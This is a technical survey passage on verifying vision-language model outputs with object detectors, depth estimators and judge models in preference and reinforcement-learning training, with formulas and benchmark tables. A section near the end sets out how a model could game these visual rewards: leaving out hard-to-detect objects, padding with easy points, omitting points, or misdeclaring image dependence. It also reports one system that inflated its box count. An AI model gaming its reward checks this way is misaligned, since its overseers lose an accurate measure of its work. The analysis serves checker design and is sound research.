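To calculate a depth-guided score, the judge lists the spatial claims and multiplies three numbers for each:

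claim score = correctness × certainty × relevance

Correctness is 1 or 0 in the scoring prompt. Certainty is 1 for a plain statement and can fall to 0.8 for one with a word such as "roughly". Relevance is 1 if the question asks about the relation and 0.8 if the claim is an aside. Suppose the question is whether the dog is nearer than the chair:

| Claim | Correctness | Certainty | Relevance | Score |
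|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dog is nearer than the chair | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| The table is behind the chair (false) | 0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| The lamp is possibly behind the table | 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 |

The average is (1 + 0 + 0.72)/3 = 0.573, which is 2.29 out of 4 points.

The formula discourages hedging. Hedging a correct claim lowers its score by up to a fifth, while a false claim scores 0 whether or not it is hedged. Even a claim with only a 50% chance of being correct therefore has a higher expected score if it is stated flatly (0.50) than if it is hedged (as low as 0.40).

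Depth Anything produces the depth map, and GPT-4o judges each claim by looking at the map and the photograph. No program compares depth values inside the regions. GPT-4o is prompted to treat the depth map as ground truth, although the depths are only estimates. Vo and colleagues' experiments give reason to doubt GPT-4o's reading of the map, since adding a depth map to the photograph barely changed Qwen3-VL's accuracy. GPT-4o may read depth maps better than Qwen3-VL does.

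GPT-4o also receives the correct answer to the question, so it can recognise a wrong conclusion without using the depth map. When the question asks for a distance in metres, the correct answer is probably its main source of information, because a relative depth map does not contain such distances.

**Segment-weighted DPO.** The training loss, which Shen and colleagues call fine-grained DPO, gives the description and the reasoning separate values of β. The part with the larger difference in score between the preferred and the rejected answer receives more weight. If ΔR_s is that difference for part s, its weight and its β are

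w_s = exp(λ ΔR_s) / [exp(λ ΔR_desc) + exp(λ ΔR_reason)]

β_s = β [1 + α(2w_s − 1)].

The best setting is λ = 0.6 and α = 0.3. Suppose the preferred answer leads by 1 point on description and by 3 on reasoning. The weights are then 0.23 and 0.77, so the description uses 0.84β and the reasoning uses 1.16β. With α = 0.3, both values stay between 0.7β and 1.3β for any scores. With α = 0, both parts use the same β and the loss is the ordinary DPO loss.

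The table compares three versions of the 8B model on SpatialRGPT-Bench. Supervised training means training on example answers, without pairs.

| Training | Left/right, size and similar questions | Front/behind questions only | Distances, sizes and directions as numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 79.7% | 83.6% | 37.1% |
| Standard DPO | 91.4% | 92.3% | 68.2% |
| Segment-weighted DPO | 95.5% | 93.6% | 77.3% |

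The gain from 68.2% to 77.3% on numerical questions is large for a loss that changes β by at most 30%. Ablations on the smaller 4B model provide some support for it. Accuracy on widths rose from 51.9% to 65.4% as α increased from 0.1 to 0.3, then fell to 63.2% at 0.4.

These results don't isolate the contribution of the depth map. The ablations vary only α and λ, and none removes the depth-guided score. Standard and segment-weighted DPO both use pairs selected partly by this score, so the gap between them measures the effect of the weighting. The much larger gain from 37.1% to 68.2% shows that the pairs were useful, but GPT-4o's knowledge of the correct answers could explain most of it. Weighting also helped least on front/behind questions, the type most directly answerable from a depth map, although these had little room left to improve. To measure the map's value, one would have to build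 the same number of pairs without it and train a second model on them.

### How wrong labels enter training

Random mistakes in the labels weaken DPO but do not reverse it. Suppose the checker prefers the wrong answer in a share ε of otherwise identical pairs, and let m be the quantity inside σ in the DPO loss. The average loss is

−(1 − ε) log σ(m) − ε log σ(−m),

which is lowest when m = log[(1 − ε)/ε]. With 10% of labels wrong, the best value of m is 2.2. With 30% wrong it is 0.85, and it reaches zero only when half are wrong.

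Compagnoni and colleagues' test of their filter is consistent with this. When they kept the tied pairs, nearly 90% of the data had a randomly chosen winner. At β = 0.2, LLaVA-1.5-7B still improved from 35.0% to 17.2% on AMBER (lower is better), compared with 14.7% when the tied pairs were filtered out. The random labels did surprisingly little harm, though they were on different pairs from the informative labels and so did not contradict them directly.

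Detector misses are more harmful because they are systematic. In SENTINEL, two correct sentences can form a pair only if both detectors miss an object in one of them, and the sentence that names the missed object is always rejected. If both detectors consistently overlook faucets, a sentence about a visible faucet can be rejected but never preferred. More training data only repeats this error because no other pairs cancel it.

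Detailed sentences are also more prone to this error, because missing any one object is enough to reject them. If misses are independent and occur 10% of the time, a single detector labels 41% of correct five-object sentences as hallucinated. Requiring two detectors to miss the same object lowers the figure to 5%, so a second detector improves accuracy and also preserves more of the correct detailed sentences.

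A false alarm can make a false sentence the preferred answer, as when both detectors mistake a cushion for a cat and the sentence mentions a cat. SENTINEL then adds that sentence to the context, so every later pair from that image includes the mistake. The parser can also introduce errors. If it extracts "people" from "a bench for people to sit on", the program may reject a true sentence.

In SpatialReasoner-R1, the labels depend on GPT-4o's reading of the images. Pairing the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring of eight answers makes their order more reliable than that of a random pair, but it does not help if GPT-4o makes the same mistake on all eight, such as misreading the depth of a mirror.

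### Learning preferences without the image

Even with perfect labels, the VLM can lower the DPO loss without using the image. Both answers in a pair have the same image, and the loss falls whenever the preferred answer's probability rises relative to the rejected one's, for whatever reason. If rejected sentences often mention bottles, the VLM can lower the loss by making "bottle" less likely in every description. It will then hallucinate fewer bottles but also overlook more real ones.

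CHAIR-DPO's Cover scores may have fallen because of this shortcut, or because the VLM used the image to leave out only doubtful objects. Compagnoni and colleagues' comparison includes mDPO and MFPO, which add a preference between images to the loss to keep the VLM's answers tied to the picture. On AMBER, mDPO reduced LLaVA-1.5-7B's hallucination rate to 24.5% and MFPO reduced it to 22.5%, both smaller reductions than CHAIR-DPO's. But Cover rose from 51.7% to 52.4% with mDPO and to 55.7% with MFPO. The image preference may not be why Cover rose, since the methods also used different training data.

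A more direct test would take a pair in which the sentence about a bottle lost, keep both sentences, and replace the photograph with one that differs only in having a bottle on the table. If the trained VLM has learned to check the image, the probability of the bottle sentence should rise sharply. If the probability stays low, the VLM has learned to avoid the word "bottle".

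## Scoring reasoning with detectors and depth models in reinforcement learning

In preference training, the checker evaluates answers before training begins, whereas in reinforcement learning the VLM writes new answers throughout training and a program gives each one a numerical reward. Training adjusts the VLM to increase this reward. If a detector supplies part of it, training reinforces any statement the detector accepts, even if the statement is false.

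### Rewarding answers relative to a group

Group-relative policy optimization (GRPO) is the usual training method in this work. The VLM samples several answers to the same question, and a program computes a reward R for each. The advantage of answer i is

A_i = (R_i − mean reward in the group) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards in the group.

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. A clipping rule limits how much changing an answer's probability can improve the training objective in one update, and a penalty keeps the VLM close to a frozen reference copy.

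Standard GRPO gives every token of an answer the same advantage, so a reward based only on the final answer can reinforce false statements in the reasoning. Suppose a photograph shows two people at a table and no bottle, and the question is how many people there are. One answer reasons, "I see a man and a woman, so there are two." Another reasons, "Two people are sharing a bottle of wine, so there are two." Both give the correct number and score 1, so training reinforces the mention of the bottle as strongly as the mention of the man and the woman. If every answer in the group is correct, the rewards are all equal and the group has no effect on training, even if half the answers mention a bottle.

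### ViGoR

*ViGoR* (Yan, Bai and colleagues, 2024) was an early method that used a detector in the reward. It extracts the nouns from a caption and searches the image for each one with Grounding DINO, at a threshold of 0.25. Objects the detector finds receive a positive score, and those it does not find receive a penalty. Because detectors are weak on attributes and relations, Yan and colleagues add a second reward model trained on human ratings of individual sentences.

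ViGoR trains the VLM on a filtered set of its own descriptions instead of using GRPO. The VLM writes five descriptions of each of 25,574 photographs, and the program keeps the one with the smallest combined penalty, using the positive scores only to break ties. It then deletes every sentence that mentions an object judged absent, and the VLM trains on the remaining text as if it were a correct description. Yan and colleagues report that combining the two reward sources works better than using either alone.

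As with SENTINEL's pairs, the detector's misses penalize detailed descriptions most. Deleting whole sentences removes true claims along with false ones. But the program scores only descriptions from the original VLM, so the VLM cannot gradually adapt to the detector's mistakes over many rounds of training, as it can under GRPO.

### Argos

Tan, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Verifier for AI Agents*, apply a similar check to reasoning. Their system, Argos, comes from Microsoft Research and three universities. They first train Qwen2.5-VL-7B on examples that attach a point to objects mentioned in the reasoning, giving the object's name and its position in the image. During reinforcement learning, Argos scores the points in four steps:

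1. Extract every point and the name attached to it.
2. Search the image for that name with an open-vocabulary detector, which returns a box.
3. Pass the box to a segmentation model, which returns a mask.
4. Give the point a score of 1 if it falls inside the mask and 0 if it does not.

The grounding score G is the average over all points and uses no human annotation. For charts and diagrams, where the detector may fail, a model trained to point at objects replaces it. A language model selects which of these tools to use for each question.

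Argos computes two other scores. The accuracy score A is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if not. Depending on the question, an answer counts as correct if it matches the reference answer exactly, if it is a number within 5% of the true value, or if a language model judges that it means the same as the reference answer. The reasoning-quality score Q is the probability that a larger VLM assigns to the answer when given the question, the image and the reasoning. Because this VLM has the image, it may assign a high probability to a correct answer even when the reasoning is poor.

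With the weights that Tan and colleagues chose (1 for accuracy, 1 for grounding and 0.1 for reasoning quality), the reward is

R = (A + G + 0.1 × Q) ÷ 2.1 if the answer is correct

R = 0 if the answer is wrong.

Suppose the VLM gives four answers to the question about the two people, and Q is 0.9 for each.

| Final answer | Points inside the mask | Argos reward | Advantage, Argos | Advantage, final answer only |
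|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 3 of 3 | 1.00 | 1.07 | 0.58 |
| Two | 2 of 3 | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| Two | 0 of 2 | 0.52 | −0.18 | 0.58 |
| Three | 3 of 3 | 0 | −1.55 | −1.73 |

The second reward is (1 + 0.667 + 0.09) ÷ 2.1 = 0.84. The last answer scores 0, although all its points are right, because a rule called a gate gives the VLM no reward for a wrong answer. Every correct answer scores at least 0.48. A group in which every answer is wrong has no effect on training, however much the points differ, because all its rewards are 0.

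The third answer now becomes less likely, although it is correct. The second answer still has a positive advantage, slightly higher than before. If its failed point marks a bottle that is not in the image, training makes the bottle more likely along with the rest of the answer. Argos discourages the hallucinated bottle only relative to the first answer.

Dividing by the standard deviation can also magnify a detector error. Suppose all eight answers in a group are correct and equally well reasoned, but one also points at a real faucet that the detector misses. That answer gets an advantage of −2.65, and the other seven get 0.38 each. These values stay the same no matter how small the grounding score's weight is, because the detector's mistake is the only difference between the rewards. If only the final answer were rewarded, this group would have no effect.

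The published formula also has difficulty with repeated objects because it takes one box for each name. If two points are both named "person", the detector may return the same box for both and reject the point on the second person. A more specific name, such as "woman in red", would help only if the detector can distinguish her from the other person.

### How much the grounding score adds

Tan and colleagues tested the parts of the reward in a smaller experiment with about 1,500 training samples. They started three runs from the same checkpoint. The first used only the accuracy score, the second added the grounding score, and the third also added reasoning quality. The table lists results, in percentages, for the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B, these three runs, and the main Argos model.

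| Benchmark | Original model | Accuracy only | With grounding | With grounding and reasoning quality | Main Argos model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLINK (visual perception) | 54.4 | 55.8 | 56.9 | 57.6 | 56.0 |
| MindCube (changes of viewpoint) | 34.9 | 36.3 | 36.3 | 37.2 | 39.6 |
| CV-Bench (counts, positions, depth) | 77.0 | 77.5 | 76.9 | 79.5 | 78.2 |
| CounterCurate (left/right, up/down) | 61.4 | 82.5 | 81.9 | 81.9 | 85.3 |
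| HallusionBench (misleading questions) | 45.8 | 48.0 | 48.7 | 49.1 | 49.7 |
| SugarCrepe (subtly wrong captions) | 85.2 | 86.7 | 87.5 | 88.0 | 86.4 |
| EB-Alfred (household tasks) | 1.9 | 13.1 | 14.0 | 14.3 | 14.7 |
| EB-Habitat (moving objects) | 9.0 | 18.4 | 17.8 | 18.8 | 20.7 |

Adding the grounding score raised four results, lowered three and left one unchanged, for an average gain of 0.2 points. The 0.7-point gain on HallusionBench amounts to about eight of its 1,129 questions, and the 0.9-point gain on EB-Alfred to about three of its 300 tasks. Adding reasoning quality, which had a tenth of the weight and used no detector, raised the average by 0.8 points. No run used only accuracy and reasoning quality, so the effect of reasoning quality without the grounding score is unknown.

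The gains in the main results look much larger, with scores rising from 61.4% to 85.3% on CounterCurate and from 1.9% to 14.7% on EB-Alfred. But the small run with only the accuracy score already reached 82.5% and 13.1%, so most of the improvement on these two benchmarks did not require a detector in the reinforcement-learning reward. On BLINK, the stated gain over the original model is more than 12%, but the reported scores differ by 1.6 points.

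Argos may still have helped before reinforcement learning began. Tan and colleagues used it to filter the reasoning examples for the first stage of training, and only about 3.1% of the generated examples were usable. All three small runs started from a model trained on the filtered examples, so comparing them cannot show how much the filtering helped.

The table also gives an idea of how much scores vary for other reasons. On BLINK, CV-Bench and SugarCrepe, the small run with all three scores beat the main model by 1.3 to 1.6 points, even though the main model had about three times as much reinforcement-learning data. That is more than the grounding score changed any result. (The small runs used a different grader for HallusionBench, so its outer columns are not directly comparable with the middle ones.)

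Another experiment gives stronger evidence that the grounding score has an effect. Tan and colleagues trained two copies of the same checkpoint on counting questions, one with Argos and one with a reward for the final answer only, and tested both on 1,500 questions of other kinds. Without Argos, the points rapidly became less accurate during training, and performance on the test questions also fell. The first stage of training had taught the VLM to point at objects, but a reward for the final answer alone doesn't depend on whether the points are accurate.

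Accurate points help a person check the VLM's reasoning, even if final answers hardly improve. But the training reward and the test both evaluate points. If the same detector and segmentation model scored the test, the result would show that the VLM's points still agreed with those models' outputs, which is weaker evidence than a human check of the objects the VLM names.

Tan and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument that combining several noisy rewards makes errors less likely. Suppose one answer is better than another by some margin on every true score. The chance that the combined reward ranks it lower is at most

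exp(−K × m × (w_min/w_max)²),

where m is the number of rewards, w_min and w_max are the smallest and largest weights, and K depends on the margin and the noise. With equal weights, each additional reward tightens this limit. But with weights of 1, 1 and 0.1, the factor after K is 3 × 0.01 = 0.03, compared with 2 for accuracy and grounding alone. The limit is loose, so this does not mean that the third reward does harm, only that the theorem is no argument for adding it at that weight.

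The proof also assumes that the errors of different rewards are independent and have the same average for every answer. A detector that regularly misses faucets breaks the second assumption, because its error is larger for answers that mention faucets.

### SCOUT

*SCOUT* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) rewards accurate distances as well as accurate positions. The VLM first describes the image, then lists the important objects with a box and a depth for each, then reasons from the list and answers. Because the list has a fixed format, a program can compare its numbers with reference values. SpatialReasoner-R1 instead had GPT-4o judge depth claims using a depth map.

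The program first pairs the VLM's objects with the reference objects, using their names, boxes and depths. It then computes two rewards:

box reward = average overlap of the paired boxes − 0.2 × number of extra boxes

depth reward = average of exp(−2 × |d − d*| ÷ d*)

Here d is the VLM's depth for an object and d* is the reference depth. The overlap measure is a variant of IoU. With a reference depth of 2.0 m, a VLM depth of 2.2 m scores 0.82 and a depth of 3.0 m scores 0.37.

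SCOUT takes its reference boxes from the annotations of two existing datasets, EmbSpatial and STVQA, so it needs no detector to produce them. Its reference depths are Depth-Anything-3 estimates, read at the centre of each box. If the estimate for a chair is 2.4 m and the true depth is 2.0 m, the VLM scores 0.72 for answering 2.0 m and 1 for answering 2.4 m. If the chair has an open frame, the centre of its box may fall on a wall behind it, in which case the VLM scores highest by giving the wall's depth.

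Depth errors can also affect the reward for the final answer. Zhou and colleagues compute the answers to their distance and viewpoint questions from the same estimated coordinates, and these two types make up about half of the reinforcement-learning questions. A VLM and human reviewers check the generated samples, but a reviewer may struggle to notice a small error in depth order from a photograph.

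Another reward tests whether the reasoning leads to the answer. The program gives the original VLM the question and the reasoning without the image, and the reward is 1 if the VLM answers correctly. Withholding the image avoids the weakness in Argos's reasoning-quality score. The reward does not catch hallucinations, because a false description such as "two people are sharing a bottle" can lead to the answer "two" as easily as a true one.

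SCOUT also changes how GRPO assigns credit. The tokens that describe the scene receive

0.3 × (box + depth) + 0.7 × (accuracy + format),

where each term is the reward after subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, and format is a reward for using the required layout. The reasoning tokens receive a similar mixture with the consistency reward in place of boxes and depth, and the final answer receives only accuracy and format. Suppose an answer is wrong, with an accuracy term of −1 and a format term of 0, but its boxes and depths are good, at +1.5 each. Its scene description then has an advantage of 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2, so training reinforces the description while discouraging the final answer. Argos would give all of it a reward of 0.

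Zhou and colleagues tested several versions of the 3B model on six spatial benchmarks.

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 55.2% |
| GRPO with accuracy and format rewards, same layout | 65.2% |
| All rewards, one advantage for the whole answer | 65.2% |
| Separate advantages, but no box or depth rewards | 65.7% |
| Full SCOUT | 67.9% |

The accuracy and format rewards account for 10 of the 12.8 points gained over supervised training. Adding the other rewards made almost no difference when the whole answer shared one advantage, but with separate advantages, the box and depth rewards added 2.2 points. Argos also gives the whole answer one advantage, which may help explain the small effect there, but the two systems differ in too many ways to be sure.

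The box and depth rewards raised accuracy most on the depth questions in BLINK, from 71.8% to 77.4%. These percentages fit a test of 124 questions, which would make the difference seven answers. Zhou and colleagues saved the model every 50 steps and reported the best-performing version, so differences of a point or two may partly reflect that choice.

Learning to state depths did not help the VLM estimate quantities in videos. On VSI-Bench, a set of questions about videos of rooms, the 7B model's multiple-choice score rose from 34.9 to 38.1, but its numerical score fell from 40.5 to 29.4. Its score for object size fell from 48.3 to 18.2. Zhou and colleagues attribute the decline to the difference between single images and video. Another possible reason is that their accuracy reward covered only multiple-choice answers.

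### Explicit Visual Premise Verification

*Grounding the Score* (Wang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) presents Explicit Visual Premise Verification (EVPV), a method that uses visual evidence to adjust the scores of individual reasoning steps in solutions to mathematical problems with diagrams, tables and other figures. EVPV ranks several finished solutions so that a system can choose the best one, but it does not train the VLM that solves the problem.

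The VLM has to state, for each step, the visual fact on which the step depends, such as "the radius is 2", or declare that there is none. Separately, an extraction model reads the image once and lists measurements, relations and parts. A program compares each stated fact with this list and gives it a support score p between 0 and 1. The reliability r of the solution is the geometric mean of these scores. A second model, the step verifier, scores each step from −1 to 1, and EVPV multiplies the score of every step that depends on the image by

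1 ÷ (1 + exp(−10 × (r − 0.5))).

With three fully supported facts, this factor is 0.99 and the step scores barely change. If one of the three has no support, r falls to 0.01 and the factor to 0.007, so all image-dependent steps become nearly neutral. Argos would still give the points in such an answer a grounding score of 0.67, because it uses an ordinary average.

EVPV gets its reference facts from another VLM rather than a detector or depth model. Wang and colleagues trained a 7B version of Qwen2.5-VL to extract them, using examples from Qwen3-VL-235B, which was also given the worked solutions. On 534 problems, human annotators found that the image supported 82% of the extracted facts and that the list covered 92% of the facts needed. Only 74% of the extracted relations, such as two lines being parallel, were correct.

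The facts helped Wang and colleagues' verifier identify wrong steps. Its score, the average of its F1 scores for correct and incorrect steps, was 67.5 with the facts and 62.1 without them. When the researchers shuffled the facts so that values and relations no longer belonged to the right objects, the score fell to 59.8, which was lower than with no facts.

EVPV's benefit for choosing between solutions is less clear. Picking the best of eight solutions with EVPV raised the accuracy of InternVL2.5-8B from 32.8% to 41.7%, but VisualPRM, an earlier step verifier without EVPV, reached 41.4%. EVPV's lead was larger for the 38B model, 55.2% to 50.7%. Since the two methods also use different verifiers, the comparison does not isolate the effect of checking visual facts.

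### Ways to game a visual reward

Reward hacking means raising the reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. The formulas allow this in several ways. The next table shows the Argos reward for a correct answer that has a reasoning quality of 0.9 and points at two real objects and a bottle that is not there.

| Change to the answer or the check | Points accepted | Reward |
|---|---|---|
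| None | 2 of 3 | 0.84 |
| Leave out the bottle | 2 of 2 | 1.00 |
| Add nine points on the people and the table | 11 of 12 | 0.96 |
| The detector mistakes a vase for the bottle | 3 of 3 | 1.00 |

The reward is meant to encourage leaving out the bottle. But a model earns the same increase by naming only easy objects and leaving out a real faucet that the detector misses. SCOUT has the same weakness. Its box reward averages over paired objects and subtracts nothing for missing ones. If four boxes have overlaps of 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.3, the reward is 0.65, and dropping the two difficult objects raises it to 0.9.

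Adding obvious points raises the Argos reward without removing the hallucination. The formula does not exclude repeated points, and one of Tan and colleagues' examples for supervised training already points at each of four objects three times. Pointing at large objects is especially safe, because a random point lands inside a table covering 40% of the image 40% of the time. EVPV's geometric mean makes padding less effective but does not prevent it. The factor rises from 0.14 with one unsupported fact among 12 to 0.50 with one among 20.

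False detections are the most direct way for a wrong answer to earn reward. If the detector mistakes a vase for a bottle, an answer that names a bottle scores higher than one that correctly says there is no bottle but misplaces another point. GRPO would reinforce that mistake each time it appeared, and could do the same for any confusion the detector makes regularly. Vague names might have a similar effect if the detector returns a box for almost any object the answer calls a "container".

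A VLM might also avoid the check by giving no points. The published Argos formula divides by the number of points, so it is undefined for such an answer. If a program then averaged only the other two scores, a correct answer with no points would score 0.99, more than the 0.84 for an answer with two of three points correct. Setting the grounding score to 0 instead would lower the 0.99 to 0.52 and remove this advantage.

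If EVPV were used for training, a VLM could exploit it in two ways. It could declare that a step does not depend on the image, which exempts the step from adjustment. It could also gain by stating a false visual fact when its reasoning is bad, since low reliability moves a step score of −0.9 almost to 0. Wang and colleagues argue that separating the declarations from the step scores reduces the incentive to misreport. In their audit, VLMs failed to declare 5.9% of the steps that needed the image, but they were not rewarded for these omissions.

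Almost all of these strategies are inferred from the formulas, not observed. The exception is adding boxes. Zhou and colleagues say they introduced their penalty of 0.2 per extra box because an earlier system, SpatialThinker, had produced more and more boxes to raise its reward. Extra boxes help because the program can pair each reference object with whichever guess fits best. Tan and colleagues also observed the loss of accurate points in their experiment, but it occurred when the reward ignored the points, so it does not show a VLM deceiving the detector.

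Neither Tan and colleagues nor Zhou and colleagues report the measurements needed to tell whether a VLM games its checker. One is the number and variety of objects the VLM names as training proceeds, since a shift to a few large, common objects would suggest that it is avoiding the rest. Another is how the detector used in the reward, a different detector and human annotators each score the same answers. If the reward detector's scores rose while the annotators' scores stayed level, the VLM would be learning the detector's mistakes.

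## What these checkers cannot catch, and how they compare with other checkers

A detector and a depth estimator can only test claims about which objects are visible and where they are. Captions and reasoning contain many other claims, and an answer can pass both checks even if all of those are wrong.

| Type of claim | Example | What can test it | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | There is a dog | Detector | Misses small or rare objects, accepts look-alikes |
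| Count | There are five dancers | Detector | Merges or duplicates boxes |
| Image position | The dog is left of the table | Detector | Picks the wrong dog when there are several |
| Depth | The dog is in front of the chair | Detector and depth estimator | Mirrors, glass and similar depths |
| Colour and material | The cup is ceramic | Another VLM, shown the box | May share the first VLM's mistakes |
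| Action | The man is throwing a ball | Another VLM or a scene-graph model | One photograph can fit both throwing and catching |
| Written text | The sign has "Exit" on it | Text-recognition model | Blurred or tiny letters |
| Identity | The building is the town hall | Image or web search | Similar buildings |
| Cause | The cat broke the glass | Judge model, for plausibility only | Accepts a likely story that is false |
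| Intention | The woman is about to leave | Judge model, for plausibility only | Accepts a likely story that is false |
| Omission | The text leaves out a missing stair | Detector run on a list of expected objects | Cannot tell which omissions matter |

Claims about cause and intention are hard to check because the evidence may not be in the photograph. If a photograph shows a cat beside a broken glass, the cat may have knocked it over, but so may a child. A judge model can rate the claim that the cat did it as plausible, but the VLM probably made that claim because it was plausible.

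The program can't catch an omission by checking phrases from the text, because there is no phrase to send to the detector. It could search for a long list of objects and compare the results with the text, but every caption leaves out most of what is in view, so an unmentioned object is not necessarily an error. A description of a staircase for a blind person could leave out a missing stair and still contain only true statements.

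### Correct objects, wrong conclusion

Suppose a VLM has to compare the heights of a sofa and a table, and it outputs, "The sofa's box is 200 pixels tall and the table's is 100, so the table is half as tall." A detector confirms both objects and both boxes. But the sofa is 2 m away and the table is 4 m away, so they are equally tall.

In *No Labels, No Problem*, Marsili and Gkioxari (2025) show GPT-5-Thinking making this mistake. The model compared heights in pixels and concluded that a coffee table was six times shorter than a sofa. Their system, VALOR, has a language model write a plan and then a program that calls three tools: Grounding DINO, a depth estimator, and GPT-5-mini for questions about a cropped object. They improved the language model and the detector separately, so their results show which kind of error each change fixed.

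| Version | Omni3D-Bench (3D questions) | CountBenchQA (counting) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B with the tools | 37.5% | 68.6% |
| With a trained language model | 43.9% | 67.6% |
| With a trained language model and a trained detector | 44.0% | 75.9% |

Training the language model helped with the 3D questions but not with counting, while training the detector helped with counting but not with the 3D questions. The 3D test has only 100 questions, so the 6.4-point gain is about six questions. Some of the remaining errors were in the logic, such as a program that compared depths when the question required distances in space.

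To train the language model, Marsili and Gkioxari had Gemini 2.5 Flash judge whether each plan was coherent and covered the attributes and spatial relations in the question, and whether the program followed the plan. These judgements need no image. Gemini agreed with human annotations in 87% of cases across 100 outputs, compared with 15% for Qwen3-8B and 7% for a Llama model, so either of those two models would have given mostly wrong rewards.

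Object checks and logic checks can therefore give opposite results for the same step. Sinha, Tilaganji and colleagues (2026), in *A Nash Equilibrium Framework for Training-Free Multimodal Step Verification*, give the example of a step that scores 0.9 for visual support, because the objects it mentions are present, and 0.2 for logic. The average, 0.55, makes the step look moderately acceptable.

### Do the VLM and the checker make different mistakes?

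An outside checker is useful only if its errors differ from the VLM's, but both models may have learned from the same photographs. LLaVA-1.5's training data include COCO images, and detectors such as DETR are also trained on COCO.

VLMs often hallucinate common objects, and Grounding DINO detects common objects better than rare ones, so it may be strongest on the objects that VLMs hallucinate most often. But its average precision on common objects does not show how often it reports one, such as a fork, that is not in the image.

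Small and overlapping objects are difficult for both vision-language models and object detectors. When Marsili and Gkioxari used GPT-5-mini to check Grounding DINO's boxes, it rejected correct boxes around small bicycles, people in a crowd and two men on a motorcycle. Their retrained detector found only five of six toilets in one photograph and two of five basins. These are selected failures, so they don't show how common such errors are.

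Vo and colleagues' results on CV-Bench allow a rough test of whether Qwen3-VL and the depth estimates make independent errors about depth order. If they did, Qwen3-VL's error rate would be the same whether the estimated order was right or wrong. Qwen3-VL alone was wrong on about 9.9% of the questions where the estimated order was wrong, and on about 6.6% of those where it was right. The difference is small and rests on only about 21 questions that both got wrong, so it could be chance. The boxes came from the benchmark, so this result does not apply to detector errors.

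Even moderate dependence between the detector's errors and the VLM's can let many more hallucinations pass. In the earlier illustration, the detector raised false alarms for 15% of absent objects, so 30 of 200 hallucinations passed. If the rate were 40% for the objects that the VLM invents, 80 would pass. Measuring this dependence requires having people label a VLM's hallucinations, then comparing the detector's false-alarm rate on them with its rate on randomly chosen absent objects.

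### When the training signal overlaps with the benchmark

A checker can also look more useful than it is when the benchmark covers the same object categories. Suppose a VLM invents a bottle in 20 of 100 descriptions and a towel in another 20. COCO has a category for bottles but none for towels. A developer trains the VLM with a COCO detector, and it stops inventing bottles but keeps inventing towels. On a benchmark limited to COCO's categories, the hallucination rate falls from 20% to zero, while a person reading the descriptions would see it fall from 40% to 20%.

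The results for preference training fit this pattern. CHAIR-DPO cut LLaVA-1.5-7B's hallucination rate by 82% on Object HalBench, which uses the same categories as CHAIR-DPO's detector, but by only 58% on AMBER. Shared categories probably don't explain the whole gap, because SENTINEL, which uses open-vocabulary detectors, had similar reductions of 92% and 59%.

Shared images cause a related problem, because a method may work better on photographs like those in its training data. Marsili and Gkioxari trained VALOR's detector partly on questions from the training sets of TallyQA, GQA and VSR, three of the benchmarks they use to test it. They did not use the answers, but the training still exposed the detector to the kinds of object in the tests.

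The overlap is complete if the same detector supplies the reward and scores the test, as could happen with Argos. A fairer test would use new photographs, include objects outside the detector's categories, and have people label the errors.

### A judge with tools and a model that segments

*Unified Hallucination Detection for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024) presents UNIHD, which covers more rows of the first table by giving a judge model several tools. These include an object detector, a GPT-based attribute classifier and web search, according to *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (2025). UNIHD can also check written text. GPT-4V detected hallucinations better with these tools than when prompted to check claims by itself.

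UNIHD can fail in two ways. In one published example, a tool returned wrong evidence and the final verdict was wrong. In another, the evidence was correct but GPT-4V did not change its original judgment. RelCheck had the second problem too, when GPT-5.4 failed to apply correct box positions.

*Seeing is Believing* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces VBackChecker, which replaces the chain of tools with a single 7B model. The model receives a whole description, such as "a red cup to the left of the laptop", and produces a mask of the pixels that match. If it finds no match, it rejects the description and explains the error. It can test colour and position together, without splitting the description into claims.

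On gRefCOCO, VBackChecker correctly rejected 74.3% of the no-target descriptions in the split about people and 72.8% in the other split. In Park and colleagues' test, the small version of Grounding DINO correctly rejected 22.8% and 16.0%. VBackChecker was trained on gRefCOCO, which probably explains part of the difference.

Guo and colleagues also tested it on 3,000 longer descriptions of objects, which 18 VLMs wrote and people labelled. About half of the descriptions contained a hallucination.

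| Checker | Hallucinated descriptions rejected | Correct descriptions accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-72B, verdict only | 83.2% | 16.5% | 48.5% |
| FaithScore | 75.3% | 44.6% | 59.3% |
| VBackChecker | 64.1% | 60.9% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4o, verdict only | 31.4% | 93.9% | 63.9% |
| GPT-4o, with an explanation | 53.8% | 81.6% | 68.3% |

VBackChecker comes close to GPT-4o only when GPT-4o gives no explanation. It catches more errors in attributes and relations, rejecting 63.4% and 64.9% of them, compared with 43.2% and 39.2% for GPT-4o with an explanation. But VBackChecker also rejects 39% of correct descriptions. If only one description in ten contained a hallucination, about 15% of its rejections would be correct, compared with about 25% for GPT-4o with an explanation.

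VBackChecker is not fully independent of detectors either. Guo and colleagues used Grounded-SAM, which combines a detector with a segmentation model, to help find the objects in its training images. Objects these tools regularly miss would rarely appear in the training data that has masks. The training and test images also come from the same collection, SA-1B.

### A VLM that checks itself

REVERSE, the system in *Generate, but Verify*, has the VLM check its own output instead of using an outside checker. The VLM learns to mark phrases as "supported" or "unsupported" from 1.3 million examples. While writing, it computes the probability of the "unsupported" marker for each phrase. If that probability exceeds a threshold τ, the VLM goes back to the last supported phrase and tries again. After ten failed attempts, it returns to the end of the previous sentence, and it stops after 50 attempts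 in total.

The next table compares REVERSE with Woodpecker on LLaVA-1.5-7B. The first two result columns are for COCO captions, and the third gives the share of AMBER descriptions with a hallucination.

| Method | CHAIRi | CHAIRs | AMBER | AMBER Cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA alone | 15.4% | 50.0% | 36.4% | 51.0% |
| Woodpecker | 14.8% | 45.8% | 30.4% | 48.9% |
| REVERSE, τ = 0.003 | 10.3% | 37.0% | 30.4% | 52.2% |
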